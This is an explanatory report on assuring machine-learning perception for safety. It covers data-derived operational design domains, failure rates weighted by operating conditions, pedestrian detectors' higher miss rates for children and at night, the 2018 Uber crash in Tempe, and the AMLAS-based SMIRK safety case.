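To check the method, Christensen and colleagues drew random points from regions with known boundaries and tried to recover the boundaries from those points. In the main test, the region was a 10-by-10 square with one corner cut off. They used between 3 and 10,000 points, repeated each run five times, and tested the result on 100,000 further points from a larger square. They scored the results by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.73 with five points to 0.95 with 50 and 0.999 with 10,000.

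That sweep used curves whose width was set by hand. At a fixed threshold, the tails of the curves added up as more data was included, and the recovered region extended as far as 3.4 units beyond the true boundary. With widths calculated from the spacing of the points, this distance shrank to 0.1. In a harder test with five dimensions, however, the method with calculated widths accepted 86% of the test points outside the true region at a threshold of 0.5. The points in these tests were also spread evenly over the whole region, which is rarely true of flight recordings.

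The flight example uses 622,110 recorded states for VCAS and 385,925 for HCAS. With the 10% limit, more than 99% of the test points inside the derived ODDs were also inside the predefined ODDs. But the derived ODDs contained only 59% of the valid test points for VCAS and 46% for HCAS, because the simulations did not cover large parts of either predefined ODD. Half of the test points were small variations of recorded states, so the recordings probably cover an even smaller share of each predefined ODD.

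In a separate test, Christensen and colleagues treated VCAS states with altitude differences of up to 300 ft in the last eight seconds as forbidden. The convex hull wrongly accepted 55% of new points from this region. The kernel method accepted 4%, or 0.6% when it was also given examples of the forbidden states.

### Does such an ODD close gaps by definition?

If engineers define the ODD to fit their data, the data will always look nearly complete. EASA requires a check that the data cover the ODD, but that check would then compare the data with themselves. Limiting the VCAS domain to its 2,001 covered combinations, for example, would raise coverage from 2.62% to 100% without any new simulations. Dataset B would likewise become complete if its ODD excluded rainy nights.

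An advantage of the kernel-based ODD is that it shows where evidence exists, whereas experts writing an ODD may declare operation safe in conditions for which nobody has any data. The affinity can also be monitored during operation to warn the crew as the system moves away from familiar states. Christensen and colleagues intend the method to support expert judgement. They acknowledge that the ODD includes dangerous conditions if they were recorded and omits valid ones that were not.

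The defence is convincing only where leaving the ODD is safe. A driver can take over from cruise control when it starts to rain, but a collision avoidance system has to handle even encounters unlike any its developers simulated. The pilot needs it most in the last seconds before closest approach.

Restricting the ODD also leaves the conditions of use unchanged, so developers should report how much of the expected operation falls outside it. For dataset B, this is 8% of driving. Christensen and colleagues could measure what their derived ODDs left out only because VCAS and HCAS already had independently defined domains. A developer with only recordings has no such reference and would need traffic statistics or another fleet's logs to estimate the missing share.

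## Weighting failure rates by how often conditions occur: an underwater vehicle

Dataset B leaves out the 8% of driving that takes place on rainy nights. How dangerous this gap is depends on how often the detector fails there, which a distance between distributions does not measure. Let $p_k$ be the share of cell $k$ in operation and $\lambda_k$ the detector's failure rate in that cell. The failure rate in operation is then

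$$\lambda = \sum_k p_k \lambda_k$$

Suppose the detector fails on 1% of images from clear days, 2% from rainy days, 3% from clear nights and 15% from rainy nights.

| Cell | Failure rate | Share in operation | Contribution | Share in dataset A | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, clear | 1% | 58% | 0.58% | 78% | 0.78% |
| Day, rain | 2% | 12% | 0.24% | 10% | 0.20% |
| Night, clear | 3% | 22% | 0.66% | 11% | 0.33% |
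| Night, rain | 15% | 8% | 1.20% | 1% | 0.15% |
| Total | | | 2.68% | | 1.46% |

Testing on dataset A would give a failure rate little more than half the operating rate. Rainy nights make up 8% of driving but cause 45% of the failures.

The formula also implies that the error in the reported failure rate cannot exceed the total variation distance multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest failure rates. For dataset A, that limit is 0.20 × 14, or 2.8 percentage points, and the actual error is 1.2. If the detector failed equally often in all conditions, even a large distance would cause no error in the reported rate.

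Language models provide an example with measured scores. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another, so its weighted score falls from 87% to 59% as the share of the harder test rises from 10% to 90%. The weighted score for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 hardly changes because its scores on the two tests are similar, according to *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that nobody had measured how often users set either kind of task.

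If the shares are uncertain, so is the operating failure rate. With the two estimates from the log of 40 drives, the detector's rate would be 3.3% or 3.5% instead of 2.68%.

### How many test images each cell needs

The failure rates are also estimates. If a detector makes no mistakes on 20 independent images of rainy nights, its true failure rate on such images could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence, because $0.86^{20}$ is about 0.05. Rainy nights could then add 1.1 percentage points to the operating failure rate. The detector in the example, which fails on 15% of such images, would make no mistakes on 20 of them about one time in 26. For larger samples without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of images.

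Engineers can divide a test set among the cells however they choose, then weight each cell's result by its operating share. The table gives the standard error of the weighted rate (the typical size of its chance error) for 1,000 independent images.

| Division of the test set | Images of rainy nights | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| As in dataset A | 10 | 1.01 points |
| As in operation | 80 | 0.50 points |
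| Equal numbers in each cell | 250 | 0.48 points |
| Best division for this detector | 203 | 0.44 points |

The balanced test set gives a slightly more precise estimate of the operating failure rate than the representative one. Dividing the images among cells in proportion to $p_k\sqrt{\lambda_k(1-\lambda_k)}$ gives the most precise estimate. This puts more images in cells that are common or have failure rates near one half. Engineers do not know the failure rates in advance, but a small pilot test can estimate them roughly.

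### Matching operation or oversampling difficult cases

Wiesbrock argues that test and training data should both contain cases in the same proportions as they occur in operation. In his example, a system recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Wiesbrock adds that both testers could have obtained this figure by weighting their results to match those proportions. Weighting also answers much of his objection to combinatorial testing, which ignores how often combinations occur.

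*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) instead calls for balanced data, with a distribution within and between classes that suits training, testing or verification. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) notes that rare conditions tend to be underrepresented in training data, which is one reason to add difficult cases.

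The two positions are compatible in testing. Software engineers have long selected tests according to an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of use occurs. But a network that is right 99% of the time makes only about ten mistakes on 1,000 representative images, and people have to label all 1,000 to find them. *DeepSample* (2024) and *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) both describe such representative sampling as inefficient. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo's method DeepEST, from *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021), picks inputs that the network probably gets wrong, then corrects its accuracy estimate for the unequal selection.

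*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines this correction with a division into groups. Each group gets a number of labels proportional to its size. Within a group, the program favours images the classifier is uncertain about, and an image five times as likely to be picked as the average gets a weight of one fifth. On handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way gave about as precise an estimate as 900 random ones. But on another set of digits, favouring uncertain images without dividing them into groups worked better.

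The classifier's confidence can also be a poor guide. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) reports that grouping images by confidence works very well when a network suits the operating conditions but much worse when it does not. When a detector overlooks a pedestrian, it produces no box for that pedestrian and therefore no confidence score.

Changing the mix of training data changes the failure rates, and the weighted sum does not predict by how much. Extra images of rainy nights might reduce failures on rainy nights without increasing them in other conditions, or they might make the detector worse on clear days. Engineers have to train on several mixes and compare the resulting networks on the same weighted test.

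### A reliability model built from small regions

A cell such as "rainy night" contains very different images. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply the weighted sum to much smaller units to estimate the probability that a classifier misclassifies the next random input. Their operational profile is a probability density over all possible inputs rather than a list of how often each named condition occurs.

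They explain the method with a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a network classifies points in a square with sides of length 1.

1. They divide the square into regions small enough for all points in a region to have the same correct label. Points with different labels are at least 0.004013 apart, so they use 250 × 250 regions with sides of 0.004.
2. They estimate each region's share of operation from the recorded points, using kernel density estimation.
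3. They draw random points from each region and count how many the network gets wrong. If a region contains no recorded point, the network's own majority vote determines the correct label.
4. They multiply each failure rate by the region's share, add the results and calculate an upper limit.

They repeated the calculation on two synthetic datasets.

| Data | Error on the test set | Unweighted average over regions | Weighted by operation | Upper limit (97.5%) |
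|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Synthetic, sparse | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Synthetic, dense | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

In the Siemens data, weighting raises the estimate because the network makes most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where most of the points lie.

The upper limits look too low. Dong and colleagues assume that the data represent operation, which would make the test error a direct estimate of the operating failure rate. But the test error exceeds the upper limit in all three cases, by almost a factor of ten for the sparse data. The majority vote probably explains part of the gap. Where the network is consistently wrong in a region without data, the vote selects the wrong label as the correct one, so the estimated failure rate there is zero. Denser data leave fewer such regions, and the gap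 is smallest for the dense dataset.

The limits are also only slightly higher than the estimates, partly because the method assumes that errors in different regions are independent, which Dong and colleagues find hard to justify in practice. There may also be a calculation error. The printed limits match their formula only if the column labelled as variances contains standard deviations. If it contains variances, the limit for the Siemens challenge should be 0.88%.

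Dong and colleagues concede that the data may not represent operating conditions, since developers usually balance training data across categories so that a network works well on all of them. They suggest reweighting the data, adding simulated examples or using records from similar products. Estimating the profile requires no labels, so engineers could also update it from images recorded in service.

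### The simulated underwater vehicle

The main case study is an underwater vehicle that follows a route, inspects equipment such as pipelines and then docks by itself. Its detector, YOLOv3, must recognise six kinds of object, including pipes, oil barrels and the cage where the vehicle docks. All the images come from a simulator. The training images show a large pool, and the test missions take place in a simulated copy of the laboratory's wave tank. The operational profile therefore describes simulated missions, not the conditions at an offshore wind farm.

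A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, so the space of possible images has far too many dimensions to divide into a grid. Dong and colleagues reduce each image to eight numbers with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and estimate the profile from those eight numbers. They then pick recorded images at random, add small disturbances to each and estimate how often the detector fails. They average these failure rates, weighting each by the estimated density of its image in operation.

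This last step appears to count frequency twice. The grid covered the square evenly, so its regions needed weights. Recorded images that represent operation already include more examples of more frequent conditions, so a plain average of their failure rates would be enough. In the four-cell example, applying the operating shares twice would reduce the weight of rainy nights from 8% to 1.6% and the estimated failure rate from 2.68% to 1.50%. For the vehicle, any double counting probably matters little, because the estimated operating profile is fairly flat and the weighted and unweighted results are similar.

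Dong and colleagues also compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to mislead it. Adversarial training lowered the vehicle's estimated failure rate but reduced average precision on the unaltered test images.

| Object | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 97.1% | 91.4% |
| Floating ball | 90.9% | 88.3% |
| Gas canister | 87.4% | 84.3% |
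| Gas tank | 99.3% | 93.8% |
| Oil barrel | 84.3% | 83.0% |
| Docking cage | 91.1% | 71.5% |

The largest loss is for the docking cage, which the vehicle has to find at the end of every mission. A single failure rate for all six objects would hide this difference. In another experiment, with a real ground robot, adversarial training reduced the precision for one-way signs from 99.0% to 52.0%, and Dong and colleagues warn that such training can make a system less reliable.

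### From a system target to a failure rate

A failure rate supports an assurance case only if there is a limit to compare it with. Dong and colleagues take causes of failure from a hazard and operability study and link them to their consequences in chains of events. In one chain, the vehicle misclassifies an object and, as a result, comes too close to the equipment. Fault trees combine these chains, so engineers can work back from a tolerable accident rate to a maximum failure rate for the classifier. Dong and colleagues propose the performance of human divers and remote operators as the benchmark, but the statistics needed to set a figure may not exist.

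The assurance case divides object detection into classification, localisation, timing and tracking, and develops the argument only for classification. That argument is based on the four steps of the reliability model, with each assumption stated as a separate claim that needs its own justification. Only the first image in which an object appears counts as an input, because later images of the same object are not independent.

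*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) provides the missing figures for an aviation example, a camera system that warns pilots when their aircraft taxis towards a "No Entry" sign. A malfunctioning alert counts as a minor failure, which may happen at most once in 1,000 flight hours. Under the fault tree, sign detection may miss a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. The system examines 12 images per sign and confirms the sign if it detects the sign in at least six of them.

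If the 12 results are independent, the probability of missing the sign is

$$P = \sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,m^i(1-m)^{12-i}$$

where $m$ is the probability of a miss in a single image. The target allows $m$ to be as high as 12.4%, and Pai sets the requirement at 10%. To check this with a margin, he calculates that engineers need at least 26,393 independent images from a representative distribution.

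Pai acknowledges that the images in a sequence are not independent. He defends assuming independence as a way to set requirements, but says that engineers must verify the system on realistic, dependent data. Dependence can greatly increase the number of missed signs. Suppose the detector misses the sign in 5% of images normally but in 55% when the sun is low, and the sun is low in one taxi operation out of ten. Its average miss rate is 10%, which meets the requirement for single images. But when the sun is low, it fails to confirm the sign more than half the time, so it misses about 5% of all signs, over 260 times the target.

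Engineers therefore have to test complete approaches to signs as well as single images. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than 2 in 10,000 takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure. If engineers counted the 12 images from each approach as independent, 2,200 approaches would seem to provide the 26,393 images.

### Whether a cell's failure rate carries over to operation

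The weighted sum relies on the detector failing as often in each cell during operation as it did in the test. Suppose the test images of rainy nights all show streets with lamps, where the detector fails 15% of the time. If half of the rainy-night driving is on unlit roads, where it fails 40% of the time, the true rate for the cell is 27.5%. The operating failure rate then rises from 2.68% to 3.68%, even if the dataset matches the operating shares of all four cells.

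Wiesbrock proposes dividing cells until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one. He concedes that this is hardly possible to do systematically but considers any approximation of the operating distribution better than none. However, weighting by an approximation can give a less accurate estimate than not weighting at all. If most rainy nights bring only drizzle, in which the detector fails 5% of the time, the operating failure rate is 1.88%. The unweighted result from dataset A, 1.46%, is then closer to that rate than the weighted result, 2.68%.

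*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which applies the weighted sum to groups of language-model agents, forms its categories from features that predict task difficulty. For a camera, street lighting may predict difficulty better than the time of day. Smaller cells make equal failure rates more plausible but leave fewer test images in each cell. Dong and colleagues divide the inputs most finely, and most of their regions for images would contain no data.

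Even within a small region, engineers have to assume how inputs vary. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, changing this assumption reverses the ranking of two networks.

| Training | Error on the test images | Estimated failure rate with disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Adversarial | 16.3% | 9.7% |

Dong and colleagues assume that all disturbances within a region are equally likely. If a camera rarely produces such disturbances, the network with ordinary training would make fewer mistakes in use.

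Research on whether effects measured in one population carry over to another suggests that differences within cells are common. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) found that a substantial difference remained after reweighting the observed characteristics, but the size of the observed differences helped predict the remaining one. If the same holds for perception, a large distance between the dataset and operating conditions is a warning even after weighting, because the images within each cell probably differ too.

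Engineers can check a cell's failure rate directly by labelling images from operation. If the 15% test failure rate for rainy nights also held in operation, 50 independent images would produce 13 or more failures only about 3% of the time, so that many failures would suggest the test rate does not apply. If the true rate were 27.5%, 50 images would produce 13 or more failures about two times in three.

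### Failures that cause more harm

A condition that occurs on one drive in a thousand can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the operating failure rate, even if the detector always fails there. Frequency alone therefore gives engineers little reason to test it. To include harm, they can multiply each term by a severity $s_k$, the average harm per failure:

$$H = \sum_k p_k \lambda_k s_k$$

Weighting failures by the harm they do can change which training mix is best. Suppose adding training images of rainy nights reduces the failure rate on rainy nights from 15% to 6%, but raises it from 1% to 2.5% on clear days and from 2% to 2.5% on rainy days. The operating failure rate then rises from 2.68% to 2.89%. But if a failure on a rainy night does five times as much harm as any other, total harm falls by 36%.

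The severity of mistakes also varies within a cell. In a version of the Siemens challenge where the points represent traffic lights, mistaking red for green is dangerous, while mistaking green for red only causes a delay. Dong and colleagues would count only safety-related mistakes in a safety claim.

A single sum lets many harmless failures outweigh a fatal one, and its result depends on severity values that people have to choose. Aviation instead sets a separate maximum rate for each level of severity, with lower limits for worse outcomes. A failure's severity level depends on the whole system as well as the detector. Pai's sign detector has a lenient target because pilots are still expected to see the signs themselves, and his analysis leaves out the system's automatic braking.

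## Pedestrians that detectors miss: tests by age, skin tone and light, and the 2018 Tempe crash

Children are rare in driving datasets, and detectors miss them more often than they miss adults. Their rarity may explain this, but so may their size, since a child looks smaller than an adult at the same distance. Annotators may also overlook small figures. Collecting more images of children helps only if the detector had too few to learn from, so engineers need to know the cause before they assume that a gap in the data predicts failure.

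### Miss rates for children and adults

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four test sets. CityPersons, EuroCity-Day and EuroCity-Night come from European cities, and BDD100k comes from the United States. Four of the detectors recognise many kinds of object, and the last four in the table specialise in pedestrians. Two annotators labelled 16,070 pedestrians as male or female and 20,115 as adults or children. Only 591 of the 20,115 (2.9%) were children. BDD100k already had skin tone labels, 2,724 light and 789 dark.

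A detector misses a pedestrian if none of its boxes overlaps the labelled box by more than half of the two boxes' combined area. The miss rates below come from the first version of the study.

| Detector | Adults | Children | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 26.9% | 53.0% | 8.1% | 38.8% |
| RetinaNet | 20.9% | 48.9% | 10.8% | 38.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 6.9% | 28.3% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
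| Cascade R-CNN | 7.9% | 30.8% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 42.6% | 44.0% |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 61.4% | 64.8% |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 59.7% | 59.4% |
| Average | 26.9% | 46.6% | 31.1% | 38.6% |

Every detector missed children more often than adults, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and test set. Faster R-CNN missed the fewest children, but it was four times as likely to miss a child as an adult. PRNet, the worst detector overall, was only 1.4 times as likely. Better average accuracy therefore does not make a detector's miss rates for the two groups more equal.

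Children make up 2.9% of pedestrians, so their higher miss rate would barely change an overall score. The average miss rate for all pedestrians is 27.5%, just 0.6 percentage points above the rate for adults alone.

### The revised figure for skin tone

In the first version of their study, Li and colleagues found that detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones, and called this a notable bias. In the 2024 revision, the gap is 0.44 points, which they no longer consider large. The other results hardly changed. The gap between children and adults went from 19.67 to 20.14 points, and the gap between women and men from 1.10 to 1.19.

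YOLOX and RetinaNet accounted for almost all of the original skin tone gap. The gap averages only 0.24 points across the other six detectors, so correcting the results for the first two could explain most of the revision. A shortage of dark-skinned people in the training data was an unconvincing explanation even for the original figures, because all four general detectors come from MMDetection, a software collection whose standard models learn from the same public images. Two of them, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, missed dark-skinned pedestrians slightly less often than light-skinned ones.

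### Children at night

Darkness made every group harder to detect. These averages over the eight detectors also come from the first version.

| Images | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 21.7% | 43.8% | 22.1 points |
| Night | 41.9% | 68.5% | 26.6 points |
| All | 26.9% | 46.6% | 19.7 points |

The gap in miss rates between children and adults is smaller across all images than in day or night images alone, because the two groups appear in different light. The miss rates imply that about 26% of the adults but only 12% of the children were in night images, so darkness raises the adults' average miss rate more. If the children had appeared at night as often as the adults, the overall gap would have been about 23 points. A team that compares groups without also separating the conditions can underestimate the difference between them.

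The data are too limited to establish that darkness widens the gap between children and adults. Judging by the percentages, the night tests included only 71 children, which gives a single detector's result a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. Averaging over eight detectors helps little, because all eight were tested on the same children. The gap widened at night for five detectors and narrowed for three. The detectors missed women and men equally often by day, but at night they missed women 3.5 percentage points more often, a difference based on many more people than the comparison by age.

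In *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues distinguish conditions with too few data for a reliable performance estimate from conditions in which the model clearly performs badly. Children at night belong in the second group if the requirement is a miss rate below 10%, since even 71 children are enough to show that most of these detectors fail it. But 71 are too few to show whether night makes children's disadvantage worse.

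### Does rarity make a group harder to detect?

Moustafa and colleagues also argue that a low share $p(o)$ of a subgroup $o$ typically goes with a high risk $R(o)$, the model's average loss on that subgroup. They support this with a formula that divides by $p(o)$. In its simplest form, the relation is

$$R(o) = \frac{C(o)}{p(o)}$$

where $C(o)$ is the subgroup's contribution to the average loss over all data. But $C(o)$ shrinks along with $p(o)$. If a group becomes half as common and the model stays the same, both halve, and the risk does not change. Rarity can raise the risk only through training, when the model has too few examples to learn from, and that is a question for experiments.

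Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, found a common group that detectors miss more often than a rare one. They tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, using a dataset that marks 17 joints on each body. From the joints, a program worked out whether the arms were bent, whether the legs were together or apart, and which joints were hidden. About 75% of the pedestrians had straight elbows, and the detectors missed them more often than the 25% with a bent elbow. A histogram of arm positions would have suggested collecting more bent elbows. (These shares describe the test data, and the training sets may differ, though it is hard to imagine a street where most people walk with their elbows bent.)

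The detectors were also worse at finding people with their legs together and people seen from the side. The weakness with side views is worrying because people crossing the road usually appear side-on. Side views made up 31% of the data, slightly more than back views at 30%, so rarity does not explain this weakness well either.

Detection also depends on which part of the body is hidden. At a medium confidence threshold, ALFNet's miss rate was about 30 percentage points higher when an ankle was hidden than when it was visible, but only about 4 points higher when the nose was hidden. The nose is often hidden only because the person is facing away, while a hidden ankle often means that a parked car covers the lower body. A dataset can include many partly hidden pedestrians but few whose legs are hidden.

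### Small figures and a size limit that favours children

Li and colleagues attribute the age gap to size, since both children and missed pedestrians tend to have small bounding boxes. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that detectors would find children as often as adults at equal size. A test of that would compare children and adults whose boxes have the same height. Khoshkdahan and colleagues did a similar check for pose, and the differences between poses persisted after they excluded small figures.

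The study's minimum pedestrian size probably makes the disadvantage of children look smaller than it is on the road. Li and colleagues included only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost entirely visible, because annotators cannot judge age reliably otherwise. Height in the image is proportional to real height divided by distance. If a camera shows a 1.75 m adult at 50 pixels from 70 m away (an assumed value), a 1.10 m child reaches 50 pixels only at 44 m. The test therefore excludes a child 50 m away but includes an adult beside them, even though a car needs the same distance to stop for either.

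If detectors miss children mainly because they appear small in the image, adding more training images of children at that size may bring little improvement, and a higher-resolution camera could do more. If detectors still miss children more often than adults who appear the same size, children's proportions, movements or clothing may be unfamiliar to the detector, and more training images of children should help.

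### Missing labels

Poor labels can damage both training and testing. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had annotators search KITTI images for unlabeled people. At least 11 other annotators then judged each box by answering simple questions, such as whether it showed a real human. At least 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, and the corrected set contains many additional small figures.

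Penquitt and colleagues did not record age, so their work doesn't show whether annotators overlook children more often than adults. If annotators do, a test that relies on their labels would underestimate how often the detector misses children. Suppose a test set contains 100 children, 18 of them unlabelled, and the detector finds 50 of the 82 labelled children and two of the 18 unlabelled ones. The measured miss rate is 39% (32 of 82), but the true rate is 48% (48 of 100). The test would also count the two unlabelled children the detector found as false alarms.

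Automatic checks miss many label errors. Penquitt and colleagues tried three methods that compare a detector's boxes with the labels and flag disagreements, and even the best left up to 66% of the errors undiscovered. The methods can propose a missing label only where the detector draws a box, so they cannot find the people a safety test most needs to include, those whom both the annotator and the detector overlooked.

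### Changing the training data and testing again

To measure how a group's rarity in the training data affects detection, engineers have to change that group's share of the data and keep everything else the same. Li and colleagues could not do this in their study of eight detectors because they used ready-made models without retraining them.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues then trained YOLOv12-S, a small general detector, for another 25 passes over the pedestrian images in CityPersons, and several of the gaps between poses narrowed. This shows that suitable training can reduce such gaps, but not that the original data had the wrong mix of poses. The extra images changed the camera, the streets and the number of pedestrians all at once, and a detector that gets better at detecting all pedestrians may close some gaps even if the proportions of poses in its training data stay the same.

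For children, a cleaner experiment would train two detectors on sets with the same number of pedestrians, matched for box height and light, but with children making up 3% of the pedestrians in one set and 10% in the other. If both detectors miss the same share of children in a common test set, rarity within that range does not explain the misses. Moustafa and colleagues propose a similar loop: find a weak condition, generate synthetic images of it, retrain and test again. However, a detector trained on synthetic images may respond to the look of the simulator instead of the added children.

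### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, at 9:58 p.m., a test vehicle of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the vehicle, a Volvo SUV, with its own automated driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the system had recorded. The following sequence comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

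| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
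| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path |

The system detected her early and tracked her until the impact, but never classified her as a pedestrian. To predict an object's path, it combined the object's earlier positions with a goal that depended on the object's class. For example, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane. Whenever her classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it never identified her steady movement across the road.

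When the system detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the pedestrian would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. The system delayed braking for one second, to prevent sudden stops for false alarms, then began to slow the car only gently. By calculation, stopping from 44 mph within the system's braking limits takes about 41 m, so it would have had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact. It had been tracking her for more than three seconds by that point.

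The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there.

### A gap in the specification

The system's design did not account for people crossing away from a marked crosswalk. It assigned pedestrians no goal of crossing there, although it could in principle predict such a path from a person's movement if it continuously classified that person as a pedestrian. In one passage, NTSB gives the victim's position away from a crosswalk as a reason the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Its later, more careful analysis treats the failure to classify her and the missing goal as separate limitations.

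The specification had a gap, and the NTSB's evidence for it is strong. Uber's engineers had not required the system to anticipate people crossing between junctions, although the company knew that this happened. Its test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing this way, and their training covered it. At an invented rate of one encounter per hundred runs, the fleet would have had about 500 chances to record such a crossing on this route alone.

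The changes Uber made after the crash support the same conclusion, because none of them depends on new training images. The system now allows for pedestrians crossing anywhere, keeps an object's earlier positions when its class changes, no longer delays emergency braking, and brakes to soften a collision it cannot avoid.

A data gap may have contributed to the unstable classification, but the NTSB does not establish that there was one. The training set may have had too few images of people pushing bicycles at night. The bicycle may also have obscured her outline, making her harder to classify regardless of how many such images there were. Or annotators may have labeled people pushing bicycles inconsistently, some as pedestrians and others as cyclists. Deciding between these explanations would require examining the training data and retraining the network. Better training data might have prevented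 the crash, but so might a better tracker with the same data, since the system could have predicted her path from her movement alone.

### Attributes that nobody listed

Uber probably would not have recognized the danger by comparing its training data with operating conditions. The company limited its tests around Tempe by speed, type of road, weather and state of the road surface, but not by light. On the night of the crash, the road was dry and lit, and the car was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the limit of 45. Judged by those attributes, the conditions were ordinary. Recordings from 50,000 runs along the same route would have matched the operating conditions there almost perfectly.

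The gap appears only if the table has a row for where people cross or what they are pushing, because a histogram shows gaps only in attributes that someone has named and that the labels record. Even familiar attributes can be hard to record. When Li and colleagues sorted images by weather, neither the two annotators nor a third person who settled disagreements could tell whether it was raining in 1,840 of 5,917 images.

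Monitoring the system in operation has the same limit. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a monitor that learns from a detector's past mistakes which conditions make it unreliable. The monitor groups similar conditions, such as clear weather on a city street by day with a certain image contrast, and estimates the error rate for each group. Engineers can read the groups and use them as evidence in an assurance case. But the monitor forms the groups from attributes people have chosen. If these were weather, scene, time of day and contrast, it would have grouped the woman in Tempe with everyone else on a city street on a clear night. It would then have rated the detector reliable for her if the detector worked well for most of that group.

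New attributes have to come from other sources. Khoshkdahan and colleagues could test for straight elbows because annotators had already marked joints in their dataset, without considering elbows a safety issue. A detector's repeated failures can also point to an unlisted attribute, as in the MLEAP Consortium's approach, but only after they occur in a test. In Tempe, the vehicle operators could have supplied the missing attribute before the crash, because they had already seen people crossing in places the system was not designed to account for.

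## Pedestrian emergency braking: from data requirements to a safety case

A safety case (another name for an assurance case) links each hazard to requirements and each requirement to evidence, which makes an omission like the one in Uber's specification easier to find. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. Borg and colleagues also released the code and 185 GB of data. They conclude that the detector meets all its requirements, but their own figures show that it misses one kind of pedestrian, a construction worker, more often than the limit allows.

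### The AMLAS method and its four demands on data

Borg and colleagues followed the method in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York. In its six stages, developers define what the machine-learning component has to do within the system, derive its safety requirements, prepare the data, train the model, verify it and deploy it. They end each stage by filling in an argument pattern, a template of claims with places for evidence. The process produces 34 documents, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage if a test fails.

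In the data stage, developers write requirements of four kinds.

| Demand | What it concerns | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Whether the data come from the intended operating environment | Images show a road within the ODD, from the height of the car's camera |
| Complete | Whether the data cover every dimension of variation | Pedestrians appear at all distances from 10 to 100 m |
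| Balanced | How examples are distributed over classes and features | Genders and ages are fairly represented |
| Accurate | Whether labels and measurements are correct | A box contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10% too large |

Label accuracy can matter as much as the mix of conditions in the data. AMLAS cites a model for diagnosing eye disease that made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled their disagreements about labels by discussion instead of majority vote. In SMIRK, the simulator supplies the labels.

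AMLAS does not require the data to cover every combination of conditions. Its example is a system that reads 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of occlusion, which makes 16,856 combinations. Developers have to identify the missing combinations and explain why leaving them out does no harm.

The method also requires a verification dataset that the developers never see, collected by people trying to make the model fail. For SMIRK, one company led the development and engineers from another ran the verification.

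### One chain from hazard to claim

SMIRK's ODD is deliberately small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings and open fields, in clear daylight and without other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, standing still or moving in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

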